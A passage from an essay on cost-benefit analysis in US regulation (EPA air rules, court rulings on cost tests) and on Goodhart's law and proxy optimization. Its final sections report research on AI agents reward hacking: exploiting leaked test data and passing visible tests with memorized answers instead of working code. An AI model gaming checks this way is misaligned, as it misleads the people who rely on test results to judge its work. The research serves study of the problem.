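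The lead example also supports the other side. In 1985 the EPA, under Reagan, published a cost-benefit analysis that strongly supported a faster phase-out of leaded gasoline. By then the agency had much better evidence of what lead did to children's blood. Both sides could cite the example, because much of that evidence came from the first cuts in lead, which regulators had to order before anyone could reliably price the benefits.

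Sunstein defends cost-benefit analysis mainly as a way to discipline officials. Without it, he argues, they may act on dogma, follow the wishes of the most powerful people involved, or adopt a policy to express a value without checking whether the policy does any good. A rule that prevents 300 deaths a year for $40 million is hard to dismiss as bureaucratic excess. A rule that costs $1 billion and yields $100 in benefits is hard to defend, even if the rich pay for it and the poor receive the $100. The method helps identify such extreme cases, but it helps much less with a rule like the one in Sunstein's own example, where the result depends on whether the analyst counts lost jobs.

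Sunstein calls cost-benefit analysis "a mere proxy for welfare, and an imperfect one to boot". People also make mistakes about what will make them happy, so their willingness to pay may mislead regulators even when incomes are equal. He hopes that surveys of how much pleasure and purpose people find in their lives will eventually measure welfare more directly. Such surveys would fix only some of the faults, because people disagree about what a good life is, and Sen's warning about people who have learned to want little applies to surveys of purpose as well as happiness.

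### The EPA stops pricing clean air

On January 12, 2026, the EPA released a rule limiting nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines, most of which generate electricity or drive pipelines. Nitrogen oxides help form ozone and fine particles, which contribute to asthma attacks, heart disease and early death. The final rule included no estimate of its health benefits, although the 2024 proposal had included an estimate of up to $670 million in long-term benefits, as Reilly (2026) reported in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*.

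The change affected much more than turbines. According to the Cato Institute, EPA rules accounted for 71% of the monetized benefits of all major federal regulations between 2006 and 2016, and 95% of the EPA's share came from air quality rules.

In its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), the EPA said it would stop putting a money value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, and would report only tons of emissions until it was confident enough in the modelling. It wrote that its past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision" because it had published single figures where the science supported only ranges. It had also often used a national average value for each ton of pollution removed, although a ton upwind of a city does more harm than a ton in a desert. The agency added that the effects of pollution become harder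 to estimate as the air gets cleaner.

Some of this criticism was fair. Susan Dudley, who directs a centre for regulatory studies at George Washington University, agrees in The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* that the EPA's methods tended to exaggerate benefits. The agency made cautious assumptions at several steps, and their effects compounded. It treated all fine particles alike, whether toxic or ordinary dust. It also valued one more year of life for an 80-year-old the same as seventy more for a child. The EPA's announcements did not always emphasize the uncertainty, either. In a 2024 press release for a stricter particle standard, quoted by Resources for the Future, the agency promised "as much as $77" in health benefits for every dollar spent.

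But Dudley wanted the agency to publish ranges and most likely values, and to fund research on which particles cause the harm. She concluded that the agency should not ignore the benefits altogether.

Resources for the Future answers the EPA's reasons one by one. The agency had published ranges for decades, its software produced them routinely, and panels of outside scientists had repeatedly approved the methods. Uncertainty also doesn't justify leaving out the benefits of reducing pollution where the air already meets federal standards, since the evidence supports some harm below them. The EPA had suggested that it might treat those benefits separately, because people widely understand the standards to divide clean air from unacceptable air. But air that meets the standards can still cause harm. *Whitman* made plain that when a pollutant has no known safe level, the EPA must choose how much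 harm to allow. An analyst who counts no benefits below the standard treats the harm the EPA chose to allow as if it didn't exist.

The institute's best point is about the other side of the ledger. Costs are uncertain too, and the EPA kept pricing them. EPA's analysis estimated that stricter limits on some turbines would cost $19.4 million through 2032, at a 3% discount rate. A looser limit on large, efficient turbines would save between $53.2 million and $106.4 million, mostly in fuel. The agency didn't know how many such turbines companies would build, so it assumed two to four in each five-year period and published a range. It also assumed a gas price and a thirty-year working life for each turbine, and counted the fuel saved over all thirty years. For the stricter controls, it counted operating costs only through 2032. (It noted that it had probably overestimated the cost of those controls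 in another way.)

Under the old method, the final rule might have come out ahead of the limits in force since 2006. The Clean Air Task Force and three other environmental groups (2026) petitioned the EPA in March to reconsider the rule. They cite a lower estimate of benefits than Reilly's, also from the 2024 proposal, of between $107 million and $505 million at a 2% discount rate. The proposal would have cut emissions by about 8,800 tons from 2027 to 2032, so those benefits come to very roughly $12,000 to $57,000 a ton. Compared with the 2006 limits, the final rule could cut emissions by 765 tons over those years or raise them by 220. At $57,000 a ton, 220 extra tons would do about $13 million of harm, far less than the $87 million that the EPA expected the rule to save in that case. This comparison leaves out the new turbines' emissions after 2032.

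The missing estimate matters more for the choice between the final rule and the stricter proposal. In 2032 alone, the proposal would have removed 2,659 tons of nitrogen oxides, while the final rule removes between 15 and 296. The petitioners point out that the EPA defended the weaker limits partly by arguing that the stronger controls leak ammonia, which also forms fine particles. Compared with the proposal, the final rule avoids 178 tons of ammonia in 2032 but gives up at least 2,363 tons of nitrogen oxide reductions. Comparing tons of different gases doesn't show which option is healthier. The EPA still had to weigh one gas against the other, but because it declined to put a dollar value on either, it didn't state how much a ton of each counted.

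The EPA could have admitted its doubts and still given readers a way to judge the stricter limits. A break-even figure, like the Justice Department's for toilets, would have shown how much harm a ton of nitrogen oxides must do for the limits to be worth their cost. Estimates of expected deaths and hospital visits, with wide ranges, would have avoided the dispute over the value of a statistical life. The EPA's objection to false precision doesn't apply to either approach.

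### The repeals that followed

In February 2026 the EPA repealed tighter limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from coal and oil power plants, and said that this would save $670 million. When the agency adopted the limits in 2024, it expected $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits, at a cost to companies of $860 million, according to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*. The priced benefits were half the costs, so a strict cost-benefit test would have favoured repeal. The Biden-era EPA had adopted the limits anyway, citing reductions in toxic metals that it could not price.

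The stakes were much larger for carbon rules. When the EPA proposed in 2025 to repeal its limits on greenhouse gases from power plants, its own analysis found that the rules' benefits substantially exceeded their costs, as E&E News reported in *Zeldin says he's saving industry. EPA documents tell a different story*. The analysis didn't count the value of a more stable climate under the 2024 rule. The agency finalized the repeal of most of that rule in September 2026. In its fact sheet, the EPA (2026) estimated savings of up to $310 billion and described the remaining limits, which it also proposed to repeal, as "producing virtually no benefit", itself a fairly confident estimate.

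By November, economists outside the agency had supplied the missing health estimates. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* valued the health losses from the power-plant repeal alone at more than double the EPA's claimed savings. It estimated that this repeal and the finished and planned rollbacks for cars would together cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. The institute used the kind of modelling that the EPA says it no longer trusts, so its figures can't settle the scientific dispute. But its estimate for the power-plant repeal would have to be more than twice the true figure for the EPA's savings to exceed the health losses, even with climate damage left out.

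### Does a benefit without a price still count?

When regulators subtract costs from benefits, a benefit left blank counts as zero. If an agency prices compliance costs but leaves out health benefits, the option with the highest score is usually the one that requires companies to do the least. Executive Order 12866 is meant to prevent this by directing officials to consider effects they can't measure, which they sometimes do.

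The Transportation Department expressed the purpose of its rear-view camera rule in money. In Sunstein's simplified version of the case, requiring cameras in new cars costs $1.2 billion a year. It prevents 60 deaths, valued at $540 million, and brings another $200 million in benefits from fewer injuries and less damage, so the total benefits fall $460 million short of the cost. But many of those killed would have been small children hit by cars their own parents were driving, and none of these figures includes what the parents would go through. In the real case, the Department cited parents' desire to protect their children, without putting a dollar value on it, and required the cameras in 2014.

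The officials in charge of the restroom, camera and mercury rules wanted them, and used the unpriced benefits to explain why they were going ahead despite the monetary estimates. The turbine analysis describes asthma, damaged lungs and premature death over several pages, but the EPA still chose limits that gave up most of the proposed reductions. An unpriced benefit can support a decision that an official already favours, but it is a much weaker check on an official who favours something else, because nobody can show that the official gave it too little weight.

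In *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (2019), Amy Sinden found that such gaps were common long before 2026. She examined 45 analyses that the EPA had made for major rules between 2002 and 2015. In about 80% of them, the agency had left out kinds of benefit that it called important or potentially important, because it lacked the data to quantify them. She concluded that comparing formal totals is often misleading in environmental law, since costs are easier to count than benefits. Defenders of the method can reply that agencies should collect better data. Better data would help with lead or mercury, where knowledge is missing, but less with the restrooms, where the Department knew what happened to people and lacked only a price.

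Other recent orders make the gap matter more. Fraas and colleagues describe one from January 2025 that requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one. The savings from the repeals must exceed the new rule's costs. That comparison leaves out benefits, even those with a dollar value. An October 2025 memo drops the requirement to analyze a rule before repealing it if the agency considers the rule plainly unlawful.

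Fraas and colleagues suggest that Congress have one of its own agencies, such as the Congressional Budget Office, estimate benefits, or pay for independent research. A president would find it harder to stop an estimate made outside the executive branch, and voters could compare it with the savings that an agency announces. They concede that the estimate would inform the public but would not by itself make the administration use it.

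## Do courts accept a cost-benefit test as the meaning of a statute?

An executive order directs agencies to maximize net benefits unless a statute requires another approach. Judges therefore have to decide, for each statute, whether Congress required, allowed or prohibited a cost-benefit test. They have reached all three conclusions, usually based on a few words in the statute.

### Brown lung and "feasible"

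Cotton dust can give mill workers byssinosis, or brown lung. At first their chests tighten on Mondays, after a weekend away from the mill, and some later become permanently disabled. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited the dust in yarn mills to 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air. It expected about 13% of yarn workers to have at least a mild form of the disease at that level, compared with 25% at the 500 micrograms the industry proposed. A union wanted a limit of 100, but OSHA found the mills lacked the technology to meet it.

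In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), manufacturers facing an estimated $656.5 million in costs argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between a standard's costs and benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to three. Congress had told OSHA to choose the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible," that no worker suffers material harm to health. Justice William Brennan wrote that "feasible" means "capable of being done", and that Congress had already struck the balance by putting workers' health above everything except the limits of what was achievable. He held only that the Act does not require a cost-benefit analysis. But he added that a standard based on a different balance would be "inconsistent with the command" Congress gave, which leaves OSHA little room to use cost-benefit analysis voluntarily.

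Brennan used an example to show why the two tests could not both apply. If a cost-benefit analysis supported a limit of 1,000 micrograms and the industry could feasibly reach 500, an agency that had to satisfy both tests would set the limit at 1,000, and the word "feasible" would have no effect.

Under this reading, OSHA still has a formula, but it maximizes workers' health subject to a constraint on what the industry can do. Costs matter only if they make a limit infeasible, so no saving to employers can offset a case of brown lung that they could feasibly prevent. The constraint is vague, so someone has to decide how many struggling mills may close before a limit stops being feasible. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought Congress had used the word "feasible" to avoid deciding how far costs should limit protection, and had unconstitutionally left that decision to the agency.

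Brennan also pointed to laws in which Congress had plainly asked for a cost-benefit test. The Flood Control Act of 1936 supports federal projects if their benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceed their estimated costs. Applying this test to a levee therefore follows Congress's instructions, but using it to set the dust limit for a cotton mill overrides them.

### "Best" and "appropriate"

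Power plants that draw cooling water from rivers trap fish against their screens and suck in eggs and larvae. The Clean Water Act requires the plants' intakes to use the "best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact". The EPA let individual plants seek a looser requirement by comparing costs and benefits at their site, and an appeals court ruled that the Act did not allow this.

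Suppose one device would save 98% of the fish at a plant for $9 million a year, and another would save 80% for $1 million. The "best" device could mean the one that saves the most fish or the one that saves fish most cheaply. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Entergy Corp. v. Riverkeeper, Inc.* (2009), Justice Scalia wrote that ordinary English allows either meaning, and that Congress's silence about cost-benefit analysis left the choice to the EPA. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, the Court held that the EPA could reasonably conclude that such analysis was "not categorically forbidden". Brennan had reasoned in the earlier ruling that Congress says so clearly when it wants a cost-benefit test, whereas Scalia took the same kind of silence as permission. The two rulings are compatible because the first concerned what an agency must do and the second what it may do, but Justice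 John Paul Stevens, who had joined Brennan's opinion, dissented from Scalia's.

Six years later Scalia went further. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to regulate toxic emissions from power plants if it finds regulation "appropriate and necessary". The agency made that finding without considering cost. In *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015), the Court held five to four that this was unreasonable. Scalia called the phrase "capacious", as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court Holds Unlawful EPA's Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2015) notes, and held that "appropriate" requires at least some attention to cost. He thought it irrational to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars in benefits. But he did not require the EPA to put a price on every advantage and disadvantage, and he let the agency decide how to account for cost.

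Even a formal cost-benefit analysis would not have settled the matter. The EPA had estimated that its limits would cost $9.6 billion a year, while the reductions in toxic pollutants that it could put a dollar value on were worth only $4 million to $6 million. The same equipment would also remove fine particles, and counting those raised the annual benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. Whether the benefits exceeded the costs therefore depended on whether particles counted under a law about toxic pollutants, which the Court did not decide.

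Justice Kagan dissented over when the EPA had to consider costs. She pointed out that the agency had considered them "at multiple stages" when it later set the limits, according to the case summary *Michigan et al. v. EPA et al* (2016). She also argued that the agency could not have measured costs accurately before it knew what it would require.

### Asbestos and "unreasonable risk"

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk", using the "least burdensome requirements" that would protect people adequately. This is nearly the reverse of the cotton dust formula, which required OSHA to maximize protection within the limits of what industry could do.

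In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned almost all asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or about $2.2 million to $5.4 million per life. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the ban down. The court examined the products separately and found that some bans would cost far more per life saved than the overall figures suggested. Brakes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths avoided, at a relatively low cost per life. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each, and banning shingles would cost $72 million to $106 million per life.

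The court had reasons besides cost for rejecting the ban. The EPA had compared a complete ban with no further regulation, and had not calculated what warning labels or stricter workplace rules would achieve. It had also declined to assess the substitutes, and the court wrote that "a death is a death," whether asbestos or a substitute causes it. An engineering study the agency had commissioned raised doubts about whether older cars would stop safely with asbestos-free brakes, and some replacement materials caused cancer.

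The court's use of the cost figures was less convincing. The EPA had counted only the lives saved over thirteen years and called the rest an unquantified benefit. The judges objected that a twenty-year-old worker would still be at risk more than thirty years after the count ended, and refused to let the EPA use the uncounted deaths as a "trump card". Yet they used the same thirteen-year figures to argue that some of the bans cost far too much. They observed that toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people over the same period as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save. The judges had good reason to send the rule back, because the EPA had chosen the short period and could have chosen a longer one. But they could not tell from those figures what a life saved by the pipe ban cost.

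Only a ban on new uses of asbestos survived the ruling, according to the EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*. The EPA did not attempt another ban under that part of the Act until Congress amended it in 2016. The amended law forbids the agency to consider "costs or other nonrisk factors" when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. Congress also dropped the "least burdensome" requirement, though the EPA must still consider costs when it chooses restrictions.

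The original law had expressly told the EPA to consider economic consequences, so the amendment does not prove that the judges misread it. The cost-benefit test was not necessarily to blame for the ban's failure either. Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, used the agency's archives to argue that the EPA could have justified the ban by putting a monetary value on its benefits with information it already had. The court's opinion gives her some support on brakes, where the judges were "tempted to uphold" the agency's figures. She thinks Democrats made a bad bargain in 2016 by accepting tighter limits on state chemical laws in return for removing costs from the finding of risk. She argues that other ways of deciding when to regulate need much the same data and value judgements.

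The EPA tried again in 2024, banning the remaining uses of chrysotile, one type of asbestos. Industry groups challenged the ban for going too far, while a union and public health groups challenged it for not going far enough. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) because none of the challengers had shown the kind of injury that gives a party standing to sue. The ban is therefore in force, but the court has not ruled on whether the EPA justified it. According to Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, the ban doesn't cover older asbestos, which remains unregulated.

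Such rules are still vulnerable in court, even though costs no longer count in the finding of risk. In September 2026 the same court threw out the EPA's restrictions on methylene chloride, a solvent. The rule had prohibited 40 of the chemical's 53 uses (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The court also threw out the agency's determination that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*).

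### An agency argues against its own rule

In March 2024 the EPA lowered its annual limit for fine particles, or soot, from 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 9. Industry groups and several states sued. The agency at first defended the new limit, but in November 2025, under President Trump, it asked the D.C. Circuit to strike the limit down. The agency now agreed with the industry groups that it had exceeded its authority and unreasonably ignored costs. The court unanimously refused in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*, decided on June 26, 2026.

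The soot limit rests on the same words as the ozone standard in *Whitman*, "requisite to protect the public health", which the Supreme Court had read to exclude costs. But the Clean Air Act also tells the EPA to revise its air standards "as may be appropriate", and the challengers argued that "appropriate" required attention to cost here, as it had in *Michigan*. They conceded that the EPA could ignore costs when it chose a new limit, but said it had to consider them when it decided whether to change the old one.

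Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for the court, answered that costs would have the same forbidden effect at either stage. If the health evidence supports a limit of 9 and the EPA keeps 12 because 9 is expensive, it has chosen the limit based on cost. He also relied on the rest of the statutory sentence, which ties "appropriate" to the provision on public health. Scalia had distinguished the two provisions in *Michigan*. The word "appropriate" therefore requires the EPA to consider cost for one kind of pollution rule under the Act and forbids it from doing so for another.

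The challengers also argued that the EPA could not change the limit before its regular five-year review unless it conducted an equally thorough review. Ginsburg found no such requirement in the text and thought it would stop the agency from responding promptly to new science.

The choice of 9 micrograms shows how much the statute leaves open even when costs are excluded. In 2020 the previous head of the EPA kept the limit at 12 because the average pollution levels reported in a group of health studies had a mean of 13.5. His successor had newer studies and set the limit at 9, just below the lowest average in the key American studies, 9.3. An expert committee that had split in 2020 now agreed unanimously that 12 was too high, but most members favoured a limit between 8 and 10, while a minority favoured one between 10 and 11. A programmer turning "protect the public health" into an objective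 function would also have to choose between the mean and the minimum, because the Act specifies neither. The court upheld the minimum as a reasonable choice that protected people in the most polluted places, and acknowledged that other choices could have been lawful.

The ruling keeps the stricter limit in place "for now" (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). The Kentucky Attorney General has asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, including the bar on considering costs.

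### Should silence mean a cost-benefit test?

An identical spreadsheet of costs and benefits can have a different legal effect under each of these laws.

| Law | May cost affect whether to regulate? | May cost affect how strictly? |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace limits on toxic materials | Not by weighing it against health | Only as a limit on what is feasible |
| Air quality standards | No | No |
| Toxic emissions from power plants | It must | Yes, above a minimum |
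| Cooling-water intakes | Not at issue | Yes, if the EPA chooses |
| Toxic chemicals, 1976 law | Yes | Yes |
| Toxic chemicals since 2016 | No | Yes |

A cost-benefit test is therefore faithful to some mandates and not to others, however good the data. Its faithfulness depends on whether the legislature required the test, let the agency decide whether to use it, or had already made the trade-off itself.

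Sunstein's *Cost-Benefit Default Principles* (2001) argues that courts should let agencies ignore trivial risks, consider the dangers of substitutes and balance costs against benefits unless Congress has clearly forbidden it. Legislators can't foresee every case, and a sweeping law may require enormous spending for almost no gain. Justice Stephen Breyer expressed a similar worry in *Whitman*. He agreed that the EPA could not consider costs when it set air standards, but wrote that the Clean Air Act does not require the agency to eliminate every risk "at any economic cost, however great".

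The asbestos case makes this view attractive because an agency that ignored crashes caused by poor brakes could defeat its own purpose of saving lives. But the agency can compare deaths with deaths without putting a price on life. To compare lives with money, it must also decide how much each life is worth and which benefits count, and a vague statute doesn't specify either.

Presuming that a statute calls for a cost-benefit test can also undo a compromise made in Congress. The senators who wrote OSHA's mandate worried that an early draft demanded absolute safety, so they required feasibility instead. In 1973 Senator Lawton Chiles introduced an amendment telling OSHA to recognize "the cost-benefit ratio" of new standards, which would hardly have been necessary if the Act already required that. A court that presumed such a test would have given employers something Congress had not agreed to.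 The presumption is easier to defend for open-ended words such as "appropriate", and easier still if it requires an agency only to consider cost, as in *Michigan*, and not to choose the option with the highest net benefits.

### Who decides after *Loper Bright*?

For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case. In *Entergy*, the Court relied on this practice and asked only whether the EPA's reading of "best technology" was reasonable, so a later administration could have adopted a different reading. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice and told judges to use their "independent judgment" about an agency's authority. The Court left earlier holdings such as *Entergy* in place, but an agency that wants to find a cost-benefit test in a statute the courts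 have not yet interpreted must now persuade judges that its reading is the best one.

Judges must still respect a choice that Congress has lawfully delegated to an agency. The D.C. Circuit applied both parts of *Loper Bright* to the soot limit. It decided for itself how the EPA could revise a standard, followed precedent by excluding costs, and then deferred to the agency's judgement that 9 micrograms was the right level.

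This arrangement makes it harder for a new president to change what a law means by replacing the officials who apply it. The EPA tried to do this in 2025, when it asked a court to cancel the limit on soot and called any future rulemaking "irrelevant". But the arrangement also makes judges' mistakes harder to correct, because an agency can no longer expect courts to defer to a better reading. Usually only a higher court or Congress can fix the error, and Congress took 25 years to rewrite the law behind *Corrosion Proof Fittings*.

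The current EPA can still lawfully loosen the soot limit. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026) says the ruling confirms the agency's power to revise air standards faster when new science emerges, and that power belongs to every administration. But to return to 12 micrograms, the EPA would have to publish a proposal, take comments and explain from the health evidence, without relying on cost, why 9 is stricter than necessary.

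## What goes wrong when a system optimizes a partial measure?

A court can rule that a formula is lawful, but the formula may still misdirect the agency that follows it. Suppose a statute tells a benefits office to decide claims "promptly and correctly". The office has ten staff hours for each batch of claims and divides them between speed, *s*, and accuracy, *a*. Suppose also that the public's gain is

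gain = √*s* + √*a*

Each extra hour on either task helps, but by less than the hour before. The office's official target counts only speed.

| Hours on speed (the target) | Hours on accuracy | Public's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

An office that starts by spending two hours on speed is too slow, so pursuing the target helps the public at first. The benefit peaks at five hours. At eight hours the public is no better off than at the start, and at ten it is much worse off, even though performance on the target has kept improving throughout.

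The target was adequate for this slow office until staff pursued it too far, so the office can fix its problem by stopping at five hours. The same target is wrong from the start for an office that already spends eight hours on speed, because moving one more hour to speed cuts the gain from 4.24 to 4. That office needs a different target, since pursuing speed more gently would only slow the damage. Zhou and colleagues draw a related distinction between selecting the wrong objective and estimating a proxy badly. More precise data on processing times would not help an office whose target leaves out accuracy.

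A very small mistake in what a target rewards can make it wrong from the start. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a program gets a large reward for reaching the real goal and a slight one for an intermediate step. After reaching the goal, the program must go a long time without reward, so it earns a higher average by staying at the intermediate step. A job centre could make a similar mistake by scoring one point for each weekly interview and 20 for each job found. It would then earn 52 points from a claimant who stays unemployed and attends interviews for a year, but only 20 from one who takes a job and leaves.

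### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts his 1975 observation that statistical patterns tend to break down once somebody relies on them "for control purposes". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes.

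The mildest problem is selection on a noisy measure. Suppose a caseworker's score is ability plus luck, and both vary equally and follow a bell curve. Caseworkers who score ten points above average are then, on average, five points above average in ability. A manager who promotes the top scorers still gets better staff than one who promotes at random, but not as good as the scores suggest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that if noise were the only problem, true performance would keep rising with the score.

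A measure can also track its purpose over the usual range but not at the extremes, as with speed in the benefits office. *Embedded Agency* describes this failure as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as a system optimizes more strongly.

Optimization can also fail when the measure is a sign of success but not a cause of it. Offices that decide claims accurately usually face few appeals, but a ministry that reduces appeals by making the appeal form longer does not make its decisions more accurate.

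The last mechanism is gaming, in which people with their own aims manipulate the measure. For example, clerks can improve their average processing time by persuading claimants with complicated cases to withdraw.

The harm depends partly on how wrong the measure can be. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on how common very large errors are. If such errors are common enough, searching for the highest scores is likely to find the cases the measure gets most wrong.

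### What happens to the qualities left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of the benefits-office result. A person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a score that counts only some of them. The theorem assumes that:

- the person has one utility function, which rises with every attribute;
- resources are limited, so that more of one attribute eventually means less of another;
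- the robot's score never changes;
- an attribute left out of the score can fall very low before it reaches its minimum;
- the robot keeps going until it has raised the score as far as possible.

The theorem also requires, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, however low, full optimization eventually takes the person below it, provided that the minimum for an omitted attribute is low enough. As long as the omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can raise the score by moving some resources from it to an attribute that is scored. This result holds for any choice of attributes and any method of search. In the benefits office, the loss stops at 3.16 only because accuracy can't get fewer than zero hours.

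Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, but include only the first two in the score. Total utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same eventually happens with every other pair of attributes.

One of their three remedies is to make the robot keep the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. In the benefits office this would be safe but useless, because all ten hours are in use and keeping accuracy at eight hours also keeps speed at two.

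Another remedy is to change the score as the situation changes, so that it always counts the attributes where extra resources do the most good. At the slow office, a little more time on speed is initially worth twice as much as the same time on accuracy. The two become equal at five hours, when the office should stop adding time to speed. The remedy works only if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to react. If the robot might destroy a lot of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

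The third remedy combines the other two. At each stage, the score counts the attributes where extra resources do the most and the least good, and the robot leaves the rest unchanged. Under further assumptions about the shape of the utility function and the resource limit, this leads to the best achievable outcome. But somebody has to know at every stage how much a little more of each attribute is worth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave to future work the limits on human rationality and the problem of combining several people's preferences.

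### Where real agencies differ

Real agencies have limited budgets, so the theorem's assumption about resources usually holds. Several of its other assumptions fail, often to the public's benefit. Ministers and legislators change targets, while clerks get tired, have consciences and don't search for every possible way to raise a number. Laws and professional duties also keep accuracy from falling to nothing, since an office that decided claims at random would soon lose in court.

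Courts and tribunals also matter because they can fill gaps in a contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) observes that people sometimes leave such gaps deliberately, expecting an adjudicator to have better information later. A claimant wrongly refused benefits can appeal. The tribunal will consider accuracy even though the target omits it, whereas no such body reviews what the robot in the theorem does.

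These protections weaken when software applies the target to every claim, and they weaken further when officials must follow the software's results, as the county board had to follow its contractor's model. An office can also do harm without optimizing fully. When the benefits office spends nine hours on speed, it is already worse off than when it began.

The assumption of a single utility function also fails, because the public disagrees about what it wants, but this failure, unlike the others, doesn't protect anyone.

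### How much optimization can a learned score support?

Developers of language models often train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao and colleagues wanted to measure what happens when developers optimize too strongly for that score. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they instead treated a large reward model's scores as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers labelled by the large one.

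As they optimized harder against a small model's score, the true score rose and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the true gain fitted a simple curve:

true gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks when *d* is α/(2β) and falls to zero at α/β, much as the benefits office's improvement peaked at five hours and was gone by eight.

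In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In place of people, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, each proxy then picked the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192 candidates.

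The highest true gain that each proxy reached grew very slowly, roughly with √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. Under exact proportionality, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40%, and doubling the gain at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. A straight line explained only 57.1%. Developers who collect ten times as much data therefore can't safely optimize ten times as hard.

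The researchers also added noise to the stand-in's verdicts, reversing about a third of them, and the pattern persisted. This is encouraging for developers whose human judges are careless. But the noise was random error around one true score, unlike the disagreement between two careful judges who want different things.

### Agents that take the shortcut

Reward hacking means raising a measured score by exploiting a flaw in it, without achieving the intended result. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on data-prediction tasks with a built-in shortcut. In one task, records from the same source, such as a single customer, appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could score well on the public test by looking up each source's past results instead of learning a general pattern, but the lookup failed on a hidden test with new sources.

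AI judges classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Among the seven models, all since overtaken by newer ones, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. In half the runs, the agent's only instruction was to get a high public score, so an agent that used the lookup arguably did what it was told. In the other half, the instructions included a warning against such shortcuts, yet the rate was only slightly lower, at 54.0% compared with 60.2%. Most of that difference came from GPT-5.4. The agents' records usually showed that they had noticed the shortcut or questioned the method.

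In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but one "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized answers to those tests. The gap between visible and hidden results grew with program size. At the 90th percentile, it widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap.

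Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad because an agent that tries to make two features work together and fails also produces a gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which suggests that part of the problem was lack of skill. Either way, people who rely on the visible tests can no longer use a nearly perfect score to tell a working program from a broken one.

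Rates of reward hacking vary widely between experiments. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tools and found rates from zero to 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling such rates, because "reward hacking" covers several mechanisms, including exploiting a learned score, fitting visible tests, tampering with the test environment and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. The benefits office has the last of these problems, which can arise without dishonesty.

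### What if there is no true score?

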